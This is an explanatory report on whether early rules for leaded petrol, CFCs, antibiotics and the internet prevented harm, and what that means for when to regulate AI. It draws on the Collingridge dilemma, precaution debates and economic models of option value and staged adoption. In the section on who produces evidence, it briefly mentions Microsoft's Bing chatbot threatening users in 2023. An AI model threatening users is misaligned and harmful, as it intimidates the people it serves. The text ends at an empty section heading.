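# Did early rules for new technologies reduce later harm? The evidence and what it means for the timing of AI regulation

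## What counts as an early rule, and how its effect can be judged

Arguments about when to regulate a new technology often rest on the claim that earlier rules would have prevented a past harm. People who want rules for artificial intelligence soon tend to cite four cases. Leaded petrol exposed several generations to a nerve poison. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer. Overuse of antibiotics bred resistant bacteria. The internet developed with few rules on personal data or the design of social media. People who would rather wait reply that early rules often target the wrong danger and are then hard to remove.

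In 2026 the most common example is social media. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, argues that privacy laws, where countries passed them at all, came long after companies had settled their business models. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, expects the same to happen with chatbots. After Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that included new safeguards for children, Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, reported that child-safety advocates' main lesson for AI was to act sooner. *Regulation Works* (2026), an essay on industrial harm, uses leaded petrol as a similar example, describing it as a fuel that lowered the IQs of a whole generation of children although no single tank caused a measurable injury.

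Each of these arguments includes a claim about what would have happened if the rule had come at another time or not at all. This counterfactual can't be observed, so it has to be inferred, and some ways of inferring it are much better than others.

### Terms and dates

In this report, an early rule is a binding public restriction or duty adopted before the harm it addresses is widespread or firmly measured. Voluntary codes do not count. A rule can be early even if the technology is old. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, nearly fifty years after they were first sold but before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

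Lock-in is a state in which an early choice has become hard to reverse. The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), in which people choose between rival technologies and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Chance events early on can then lead the whole economy to adopt one technology, even if it is not the better one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily change that. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, uses the example of railway gauges. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. Rules can also become locked in once firms have built around them and officials have grown used to enforcing them, so both sides of the debate over when to regulate appeal to the idea.

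A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the concept in a 1992 working paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, using the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) points out that most technologies have these properties to some degree, so there is no clear line between general-purpose technologies and others.

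Of the four cases, only the internet is a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it alongside steam and electricity. Tetraethyl lead was a fuel additive for a general-purpose technology, the internal combustion engine. CFCs are a family of chemicals, and antibiotics are a class of drugs. All three were very widely used, but wide use alone does not make something a general-purpose technology.

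The distinction matters in practice because a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, which is one of the six marks Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey give in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. A government could order refiners to take the lead out of petrol and leave the cars running, but it could not have replaced the internet with something else that did the same job, so rules could only apply to particular uses of the internet or features of its design. It is also hard to recognise a general-purpose technology in time. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, with no definite moment of change in between. The internet's spread also came as a surprise.

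The main dates run as follows.

| Case | First sale | First serious warning | First binding rule | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922, from a chemist in the US Public Health Service | 1924, local bans, later lifted | 1973–1986, federal phase-down |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland on ozone | 1975, Oregon's law against CFC spray cans | 1987, Montreal Protocol |
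| Antibiotics | 1945, penicillin on general sale in the US | 1945, Alexander Fleming on resistance from low doses | 1947, Britain's prescription-only law for penicillin | 2006, EU ban on growth promoters in animal feed |
| Internet (personal data) | 1989, commercial dial-up access | 1973, US government report on computerised records | 1995, EU Data Protection Directive | 2016, EU General Data Protection Regulation |

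Several of these entries depend on a choice about which rule or harm to count. Antibiotics have no single main rule, and the 2006 ban covers farms but not hospitals. The internet row covers only the misuse of personal data. A row for online fraud or teenage mental health would have different dates, and a few European countries had national data laws well before 1995. Still, the gap between the first warning and the main rule was 13 years for CFCs and more than 40 years in every other row. These gaps make the claim appealing, but they don't show whether the delay caused the harm.

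### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual explanation for such delays comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because other things have grown up around the technology and would have to change with it.

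Collingridge's own example was the car. According to Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers in 1908 could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or lead in petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but little can be done about them quickly. A British Royal Commission that studied the dangers of motor cars in 1906 illustrates how hard the later harms were to foresee. According to Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, it considered the chief danger to be the dust cars threw up, so an early rule based on its advice would have targeted dust.

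*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report, adopts a modern version of the same problem from an international scientific review and calls it the "evidence dilemma". It warns that measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

Croy thinks Collingridge overstated the dilemma, because the ability to predict a technology's effects improves gradually and depends on how much of the technology is new. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about those of the petrol car. Croy makes a similar complaint about Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. Keeping a decision correctable itself costs money, and without some forecast of the likely mistakes, nobody can judge how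 much to spend on it.

The historical record is also evidence against the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, distinguishes knowing which response to choose from being able to carry it out, and examines how industrial democracies managed environmental and safety risks over four decades. They did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, and struggled when the mechanism of harm was itself a discovery, as with CFCs, one of the article's examples.

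By that division, leaded petrol and CFCs are nearly opposite cases. When leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, though they disagreed about small doses. Nobody connected CFCs with the ozone layer until 1974, when they had been on sale for over forty years. Collingridge's car example can therefore mislead. No one in 1908 could have predicted leaded petrol, but the warning about it came before it first went on sale fifteen years later.

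The internet is another example of why we need to ask separately, for each harm of a technology, whether anyone foresaw it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, argues that governments could not possibly have anticipated today's disinformation when the global network was spreading. That may well be right, but the argument is much less convincing for personal data, since officials had discussed the dangers of computerised records since the early 1970s.

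### Five links in the claim

Knowledge and control are only part of what the claim requires. For an early rule to have prevented the harm at a price worth paying, five things all had to be true at the date in question:

- Someone knew of the danger, or had good enough grounds to suspect it.
- A rule was politically possible.
- Firms and users would have obeyed it.
- A substitute existed, meaning another product or method that did the same job without the harm.
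- Harm would have fallen by more than the rule cost, counting any harm done by the substitute.

Modest doubts about each link can make the whole claim unlikely. If a historian is 80% confident in each of the five links, and the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% confidence in each, it is about 59%. For even odds on the whole claim, the historian would need about 87% confidence in each link.

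The links are probably not independent, however, and this can greatly change the chance that all five hold. If we know only that each link has an 80% chance, the chance of all five together could be anywhere from zero to 80%. For instance, a good substitute makes a rule cheaper and easier to pass and obey. If a substitute has an 80% chance of existing, and each of the other four links has a 90% chance when it does, the whole chain holds with a probability of about 52%, compared with 33% if the links were independent.

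One link can also become less likely as another becomes more likely, and Collingridge's dilemma amounts to a claim that this happens with knowledge and control. In an invented example, the chance that anyone knows enough rises from 20% early on to 80% later, while the chance that a rule is possible falls from 80% to 20%. Multiplying the two chances gives 16% at both dates, so whether there was a better time to act depends on the years in between. If both chances are 50% midway, their product is still only 25%, but if both are 70%, it is 49%, and there was a real window for action. Croy's view that prediction improves gradually is in effect a reason to expect such windows.

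A link in this calculation can hold in part, since a rule that only half of all firms obey may still prevent a good deal of harm. The 33% figure is how much confidence the historical claim deserves. The rule could still have been worth adopting, because a one-in-three chance of averting an enormous harm can easily justify a precaution that imposes little burden.

### Kinds of evidence

Natural experiments are the best available evidence on how much harm a rule prevented. In a natural experiment, a change reaches some places or people and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A common way to analyse one is difference-in-differences.

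A difference-in-differences study compares the change in an outcome where a rule took effect with the change over the same years where no such rule applied. For example, if average blood lead fell by 8 units in a city with the rule and by 3 in a similar city without it, the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 5 units. This estimate is sound only if blood lead would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the rule.

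Another way to judge an early rule is to compare countries that regulated early with countries that regulated late. Sweden banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, twenty years before the EU-wide ban took full effect, so a researcher can study what difference the earlier ban made. These comparisons are weakened by the fact that countries choose when to act. A country that moves early may be richer or more worried than its neighbours, or have less industry to protect, and any of these could affect the outcome independently of the rule. But the comparisons have an advantage over many natural experiments because they directly address timing.

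Simulations of a world without the rule rank third. They are sometimes the only option. Controls on CFCs, for example, affect the whole ozone layer, which leaves no unaffected one for comparison, so modellers simulate the atmosphere with and without the controls. They can check the chemistry in these models against measurements, but not the assumption about how fast CFC use would otherwise have grown, and much of the estimated benefit may depend on that assumption.

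Historians' judgement is the weakest evidence for the size of an effect, but it is nearly the only evidence for some of the other links. Letters, hearings and company records can show whether a ban could have passed in 1925 and what officials had read by then, which a blood-lead survey cannot. But historians read these records knowing which warnings proved right, so those warnings look weightier than they did at the time, among all the others that did not.

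Most of the strong evidence concerns rules at the date they were actually introduced, and it doesn't show that they would have worked sooner, because conditions change in the meantime. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that advocates of control often lose at first and win later, because by then the harm has grown too large to dismiss and engineers have shown that controls are feasible. In the United States, the move to unleaded petrol in the 1970s owed much to the catalytic converter, an exhaust-cleaning device that lead destroys and that no car had in 1925. A study that finds large health gains from the American phase-down therefore provides a lot of evidence about the damage lead did, but little about whether refiners in 1925 could have used another additive, at what price, or whether any authority could have made them use it.

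## The case for acting early and the case for waiting

The two sides tend to argue about different links of the five, so each often leaves the other's best point unanswered. Supporters of early rules mostly argue that somebody knew enough to act, and that the chance to act easily soon passed. Those who prefer to wait mostly argue that nobody could have written a good rule at the time, and that a bad one would have done more harm than anyone can now see.

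### Acting on incomplete evidence

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has made the fullest historical case for early rules. It asked outside specialists to write the histories of asbestos, CFCs, farm antibiotics and other hazards, and its editors drew conclusions from them in *Twelve late lessons* (2001). In many of the cases, regulators had adequate information about the hazard, or could have had it, long before they acted decisively, often by decades and occasionally by more than a century.

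One reason for the delay is that people mistake "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". The editors' main example, which they call a classic case, is Britain's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, which was identified in 1986. The government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of certain dangers, but nobody was looking for it. Research into whether cows pass the disease to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they do. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, began only in 1996. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food supply.

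The same mistake is possible even when researchers have looked for harm. Scientists usually report an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in 20. This convention limits false alarms, but it doesn't limit the risk of missing a real harm. Suppose a small study has a 30% chance of detecting a harm that is real and a 5% chance of reporting one that is not. Someone who thought the harm was 50% likely before the study should still consider it about 42% likely after the study finds nothing.

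The European Environment Agency proposes that the standard of proof vary with what is at stake. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a regulator facing a serious and lasting danger should act on "reasonable grounds for concern", a phrase from the European Commission's policy on precaution. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the Agency's second volume of cases, defends this by arguing that wrongly permitting a dangerous technology does more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. By the time strong proof arrives, the harm has usually spread and the technology has become hard to replace, much as Collingridge described. Firms may also have modified the product by then, which lets them claim again that it is safe.

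Suppose that adopting a rule now instead of in ten years would cost 5 and, if the danger is real, prevent harm worth 100. Acting now then pays off on average if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 5%, which is far short of scientific proof. But this calculation should count only the harm that depends on acting now. If a later rule could still undo 80 of the 100, the chance has to exceed 25%.

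That is why the Agency puts so much weight on irreversibility. CFCs were new, long-lasting gases that would spread around the world. The editors argue that chemists could have deduced from the start that any problem with them would take many years to go away, even though nobody could have guessed that the problem would be ozone. This responds to Collingridge by giving a reason for caution that does not depend on foreseeing the particular harm. It is less helpful for deciding what the rule should have been. CFCs replaced refrigerants that were more dangerous in ordinary use, so a general rule against persistent new chemicals would have kept the older refrigerants in use.

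The Agency's histories provide much stronger evidence about who knew what than about whether acting would have been worthwhile. The editors acknowledge that their contributors, mostly technical experts, found the costs and benefits of action the hardest question to answer. In most of the cases, the warning also proved right, so we can't use them to estimate how often a regulator who acted on warnings of that quality would have been wrong.

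### Who produces the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI and adds that companies control what evidence they disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of its cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the documents can lose them a lawsuit. Regulators who wait for evidence therefore depend partly on disclosure by the companies they might regulate.

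Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more evidence as a way to delay. They ask the reader to guess the sources of three quotations, all of them calls for firmer evidence before anyone acts. One is from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill. The paper ends with a quotation from S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

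The resemblance is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but not a reason to think they are wrong, because someone facing a false alarm would use the same words. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single group. They single out a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy that did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. Yet several of the seventeen, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, went on to lead or advise *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends many of the disclosure measures that Casper and colleagues want.

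Both groups could reach that position because thin evidence has different implications for different kinds of rule. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Poor understanding of a risk can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports are how regulators come to understand the risk. If a duty to register large models proves pointless, some companies will have done unnecessary paperwork. That burden is so small that, by the calculation above, even a small chance of a serious danger would justify it.

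People who favor waiting doubt that the cost is low. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony to Congress in September 2025. The argument is that large firms can afford compliance costs that small firms cannot. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome items on their list. That is a good answer if the rules cover only those developers, but a poor one if the threshold is later lowered to include smaller firms. Casper and colleagues also address the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, arguing that it would do so only if the information persuaded lawmakers that such rules were necessary.

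*The California Report*, which takes no position on any bill, extends the argument by counting theory, simulations and comparisons with past cases as evidence that policymakers can use. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, for example, to know that it would do great damage. The report's best example is global warming, which ExxonMobil's researchers modelled with 63% to 83% accuracy decades before most of it happened. But those researchers relied on well-understood physics, and the report acknowledges that the science of evaluating AI models is immature. Forecasts of what future AI models will do therefore deserve less trust than climate forecasts.

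### Whether the chance to act passes

Even good evidence would not settle when to regulate if regulators could act just as easily later. *The California Report* argues that they often can't, because policy windows close. Its main example is the internet, whose designers left security flaws that later became very costly to fix. Another argument for acting early is political: a young industry may grow rich enough to block rules it dislikes.

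Tobacco is the usual example. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, when cigarette companies were already large and well organised. They funded research that made the science look unsettled. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single, cautiously worded warning on each packet. The companies had lobbied for that wording over stronger warnings, and had fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. Weak federal law then overrode states' efforts to go further.

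People who favour waiting can cite the same story, because a rule eventually held the states back. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) draws on the economists George Stigler and Mancur Olson to argue that regulated firms tend to shape the rules that bind them. A few firms stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Once the rule exists, those firms defend it. Dickinson adds that American agencies often leave a rule alone because the procedures for revising it are so slow and legally risky. An essay in Lawfare concludes that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that their early mistakes become obstacles that are hard to remove. Showing that rash action is the more common error would require a count of cases, not just examples.

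Olson's reasoning applies equally to both stories. Organised firms have an advantage whether they want to stop a rule or keep one, so the outcome depends on which firms exist at the time and what they want. One advantage of acting early is that the industry is still small. However, the people whom the technology will harm are even less organised at that stage, and most of them don't know that they are at risk. Since advocates of control often win only once the harm is plain, control may become politically easier even as it becomes technically harder.

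### Chatbots and the rules social media never had

The comparison between chatbots and social media is based on the window argument. Dana Suskind, a professor of paediatrics whom Huamani and Ortutay interviewed, hopes that "we're not going to sleepwalk into this next tech revolution". Belli traces what went wrong with social media to data access, which companies gave outside researchers voluntarily and later took away. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Twitter began charging academics heavily for data in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Belli would like something closer to food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take samples to check.

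The most direct reply comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (January 2025) attacks the assumption that early rules would have led to a better online world. It has four steps:

- People disagree about what a better online world would be. Some wish that platforms had removed more harmful content, and others that they had removed less.
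- People who share a goal disagree about the means. Congress has tried for years to pass a privacy law, and is still stuck on questions such as whether individuals may sue and whether federal law should override state laws.
- Rules that do pass often have unintended effects. A law against online sex trafficking can put sex workers in danger.
- Nobody can foresee what a technology will look like in 20 years. Since lawmakers can't agree on social media rules now, they could hardly have agreed 20 years ago, when they knew less.

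The second and fourth steps seriously weaken the claim that Congress should simply have acted in 2005, because they cast doubt on whether a rule was politically possible and whether anyone knew what to put in it. Kristin Bride, a parent who campaigns for social media reform and welcomed the Meta settlement, raised a similar difficulty about AI when she asked Huamani and Ortutay, "How are we going to get at what we don't know is coming?"

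However, this reply does not fully make ITIF's case, because disagreement over which rule is best does not mean that having no rule was better than any of them. ITIF also says that Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago, which concedes the case for acting early on one of the main harms. The first step of the reply applies to some rules much more than others. A ban on children's accounts or a duty to remove certain posts requires a view of what the online world should be like, but a duty to let researchers see the data does not, and people on both sides of the argument over content could have used the results.

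ITIF's latest position reflects this difference. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects that many of the nearly 100 state chatbot bills copy measures that did not work for social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. But Ambrose supports transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards against documented harms. The remaining dispute with Belli is mostly about undocumented harms and whether anyone outside the companies will be able to document them.

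### Permissionless innovation

ITIF's reply concerns one comparison, while Thierer argues more generally that waiting should be the normal policy, an approach he calls permissionless innovation. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach in which inventors need approval first. He sets out his reasoning in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a Technology Liberation Front essay.

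The first premise is that the harm done by a restriction is largely unseen. People injured by a product can complain, and reporters can find them, but when a rule stops someone from inventing a product, nobody knows what they have lost. Officials therefore hear more about the harms of being too lax than about those of being too strict, and will tend to be too strict even if they are honest and careful.

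The second premise is that engineers learn mainly through trial and error. A rule that prevents failures also prevents people from finding out what fails and how to fix it. Such a rule can guard against dangers that never appear and miss the ones that do. Thierer adds that these mistakes tend to last, citing a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated.

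The first premise is correct but incomplete, because harms can also go unseen. A child who loses a few IQ points to lead has no way of knowing it. The European Environment Agency also argues that restricting one product often pushes inventors towards another, and cites asbestos and CFCs as examples. This argument holds where a substitute is within reach, but it is much less reassuring for a general-purpose technology, which has no close substitute. Thierer's point about unseen losses therefore has more force for the internet or AI than for a fuel additive.

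People learn most from trial and error when errors appear quickly, are easy to trace and can be reversed. A chatbot's mistake about a train time meets all three conditions. The damage from leaded petrol met none of them well, because it was spread thinly over millions of people and took decades to measure. The Deloitte figure is weaker support than it looks, because a rule that nobody has updated may be obsolete or may still be working.

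In the Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer does accept strict precaution where the potential harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life, and puts autonomous weapons in this class. Many people who want early rules for frontier AI believe it belongs there too. Thierer thinks the vast majority of AI systems do not, and that critics must prove their case with a proper cost-benefit analysis. Much therefore depends on how anyone could show that a harm would be catastrophic before it happens.

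### Whether existing law is enough

Existing laws apply to AI even while lawmakers wait to write new ones. In his 2025 testimony to the House energy committee, Thierer lists laws that already cover AI, including those on deceptive practices, civil rights, product recalls and defective products. The R Street Institute cites the Massachusetts attorney general, whose office said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. Dickinson argues that such general law is better than a new statute because it doesn't require lawmakers to predict anything. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and judges can refine the law as disputes arise.

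This is a strong reply to anyone who describes a new technology as unregulated. But courts mostly act after an injury, and only if someone can trace it to a defendant. US states settled their tobacco claims in 1998, more than 40 years after the key studies, and the companies paid at least $200 billion over the next 25 years. In the recent Meta settlement, states also held the company to account, but years after the risks to children first became apparent. For some harms, a lawsuit may never succeed. A child with raised blood lead could not have shown which refiner's petrol was responsible, and nobody can trace a skin cancer to a particular spray can.

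The threat of a lawsuit can still prevent harm if companies expect to pay. They are much less likely to expect this when the harm will appear decades later, when proof is difficult, or when the damages would exceed what the company is worth.

### Facts and the burden of proof

A good part of the disagreement is about facts: how often early warnings turn out to be right, how much more control costs after ten years of growth, how often governments repair a bad rule, and whether a court could have dealt with the harm in time. Two people who agreed on all of these could put the same numbers into the sum above. The histories of lead, CFCs, antibiotics and the internet can narrow the range of answers, but they can't settle them for a technology with different properties.

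The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it nearly always is early on. ITIF (2019) takes the precautionary principle to mean that whoever proposes a technology must prove it safe. A Hawaii bill on AI, quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, explicitly shifts the burden in this way. Thierer wants the opposite presumption, that an innovation is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

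The principle also comes in a weaker form, and the two sides are often arguing about different versions. The European Environment Agency mainly asks that regulators be free to act when they can show reasonable grounds for concern, even without full proof. Sweden's 1973 law on chemicals went further. Officials needed only a scientific suspicion of risk to act, and manufacturers had to establish safety beyond all reasonable doubt. Someone can reject the Swedish standard, which few general-purpose technologies could have met, and still accept the Agency's.

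Historical evidence alone cannot settle where the burden should lie, because the answer depends partly on who ought to bear the risk of a mistake. The people who gain from a technology are often not the people it harms. Leaded petrol made motorists' engines run better, but much of the damage fell on young children, who had no say. Someone who thinks nobody should have to run such a risk without consenting will put the burden on the seller, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, while someone who cares mainly about the total of benefits and harms will put it wherever mistakes do the least damage overall.

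A government can also place only part of the burden of proof on companies. Lawyers distinguish a duty to produce evidence from a duty to persuade, and compulsory testing and incident reporting impose only the first. The company has to supply the information, but the regulator still has to show that a restriction is justified. Casper and colleagues want such duties now, and ITIF's support for transparency comes close to accepting some of them. The two sides still disagree strongly about requiring developers to obtain a licence before release, which would put both burdens on the developer.

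## The case for moving gradually and adjusting the rules

Besides acting now or waiting, governments can let a technology spread slowly, starting where a failure would do the least damage, and tighten or loosen the rules as evidence comes in. People who favour this approach share the worry of those who would act now that some harms can't be undone, and the worry of those who would wait that some losses caused by rules can't be undone either. Economists have modelled the problem since the 1970s. Their models show which facts determine when a technology needs rules, but can't settle the question for a particular technology.

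### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict it when the project is irreversible and the costs will become clearer with time.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide in ten years. A dam built now brings a benefit of 10 in the first ten years. After that, it is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40, and the government will know which by then. Building now is worth 20 on average, 10 from the first ten years and 10 from the years after. Waiting is worth 30 on average, because the government will build only if the dam is worth 60, which has a 50% chance. An official who overlooked that the government would learn the dam's later value would value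 waiting at only 10, and would build now. The option value is 20, the difference between the two estimates of what waiting is worth.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that anyone who ignores future information will overrate an irreversible project, but that the project may still be worth starting today. If the dam brought a benefit of 25 in its first ten years, for example, building now would be worth 35, which is more than the value of waiting.

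### Two kinds of irreversibility

Rules can impose irreversible costs too. A power station that has installed equipment to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if acid rain turns out to do less damage than people feared. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) combines in one model these policy costs, which are a reason to act later, and irreversible environmental damage, which is a reason to act sooner.

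In Pindyck's main example, industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and ending the emissions permanently would cost $2 billion that nobody could recover. Each ton in the environment does an estimated $20 of harm a year, and about 2% of the pollutant there disappears annually. Pindyck discounts future costs and benefits by 4% a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend acting at once, because the harm exceeds the $16 a ton needed to justify the policy. But the estimate of harm is uncertain and typically moves up or down by about 20% a year. When Pindyck accounts for that uncertainty, he finds that the government should wait until the estimate reaches $32. If the estimate falls, the government will have saved $2 billion, and if it rises, the government can still act.

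Waiting is better here even though the pollution lasts so long, because a year's delay adds only one year's emissions, while adopting the policy commits the government to the whole cost. Slower decay strengthens the case for acting earlier. If the pollutant never broke down, the two thresholds would fall to about $11 and $21, but uncertainty would still double the level of harm that justifies acting.

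This result assumes that the policy's whole cost is unrecoverable, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme. He also describes an earlier model by the economist Charles Kolstad, in which pollution is permanent and the policy has no unrecoverable cost. In that model, the faster people learn, the less they should pollute at the start. If the policy also has unrecoverable costs, faster learning could justify either more or less pollution at the start. A rule that the government can lift with little unrecoverable cost should therefore come earlier than one that it can't, and this is the main argument for making early rules adjustable.

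The harm in Pindyck's example also changes gradually from year to year. A government that expected a sudden disaster would have less reason to think it could still act in time.

### The Acemoglu–Lensman model

Regulators of a general-purpose technology also have to decide where to allow it first. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, first circulated in 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.

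Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage. Some can switch back to the old technology and escape further damage, but others cannot. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none is coming.

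| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | What the new technology produces per unit of its quality | 1 |
| δ | A sector's yearly damage after a disaster, in the same units | Differs by sector |
| q | The new technology's lead in quality (the logarithm of new quality divided by old) | 0.2, a lead of about 22% |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate on future benefits and harms | 5% |
| gN, gO | Yearly growth in quality of the new and old technologies | 4% and 2% |
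| μ | Current belief that a disaster will come | 20%, later 5% |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is to be one | 0.1, an average wait of 10 years |
| η | Chance that a sector using the technology can't switch back | 0.5 |
| L | The damage below which a sector should adopt | To be calculated |

A sector should adopt the new technology if this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. Per unit of the new technology's quality, the gain is α − e^(−q), where e^(−q) is what the old technology would have produced. The expected loss is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck with the new technology, μλη, multiplied by the loss from being stuck. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output, worth e^(−q)/(ρ − gO) today, and also suffers damage beyond what the new technology produces, worth (δ − α)/(ρ − gN) today.

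Setting the gain equal to the expected loss gives the threshold L:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

In a sector where the damage would be 1.3, the gain from adopting is about 0.18 a year. The loss from getting stuck is about 57, of which 27 is lost output and 30 is damage. If people think a disaster is 20% likely, the yearly chance of getting stuck is 1%. The expected loss is then 0.57 a year, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait. If they think a disaster is only 5% likely, the expected loss falls to 0.14 and the sector should adopt.

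For the economy as a whole, L is about 0.91 when the belief is 20%. No sector should adopt in that case, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their main case that damage in every sector is at least α, which is 1 here. When the belief is 5%, L rises to about 1.45. If damage is spread evenly across sectors from 1 to 5, as in their illustration, the sectors with damage below 1.45 should adopt, which is about 11% of them.

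This comparison keeps the new technology's lead fixed. But it would take nearly 16 years without a disaster for the belief to fall from 20% to 5%, and the lead would grow in the meantime. L would then be about 2.4, and about 35% of sectors should adopt. With somewhat different numbers, including an average wait of 20 years for any disaster, Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

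### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly. In the example with a 5% belief and a fixed lead, raising gN from 4% to 4.5% lowers L from about 1.45 to 1.23. The sector with damage of 1.3 should now wait, because its expected loss has risen from 0.14 to 0.22.

This follows from the assumption that damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it. Damage therefore grows at the same rate as the technology. With a discount rate of 5%, raising growth from 4% to 4.5% halves the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which doubles the present value of the damage. Faster growth also places more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of their value.

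If damage stayed the same size while the technology improved, faster growth would be a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that this holds in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Even with large damage, faster growth can speed up adoption for a while, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. Raising the discount rate in the example from 5% to 6% increases L from 1.45 to about 2.04, and the share of sectors that should adopt from 11% to 26%. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values are hugely uncertain. The model is more useful for showing that the sectors that should adopt first are those where a disaster would do little damage and people could easily switch back.

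Firms left to themselves will adopt too early, because they consider only the damage they would bear themselves. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax on use that varies by sector would fix both problems, but the government would need to know a lot about the damage in each sector. A simpler policy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and bars the rest from using it until a set date.

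### Whether waiting teaches anything

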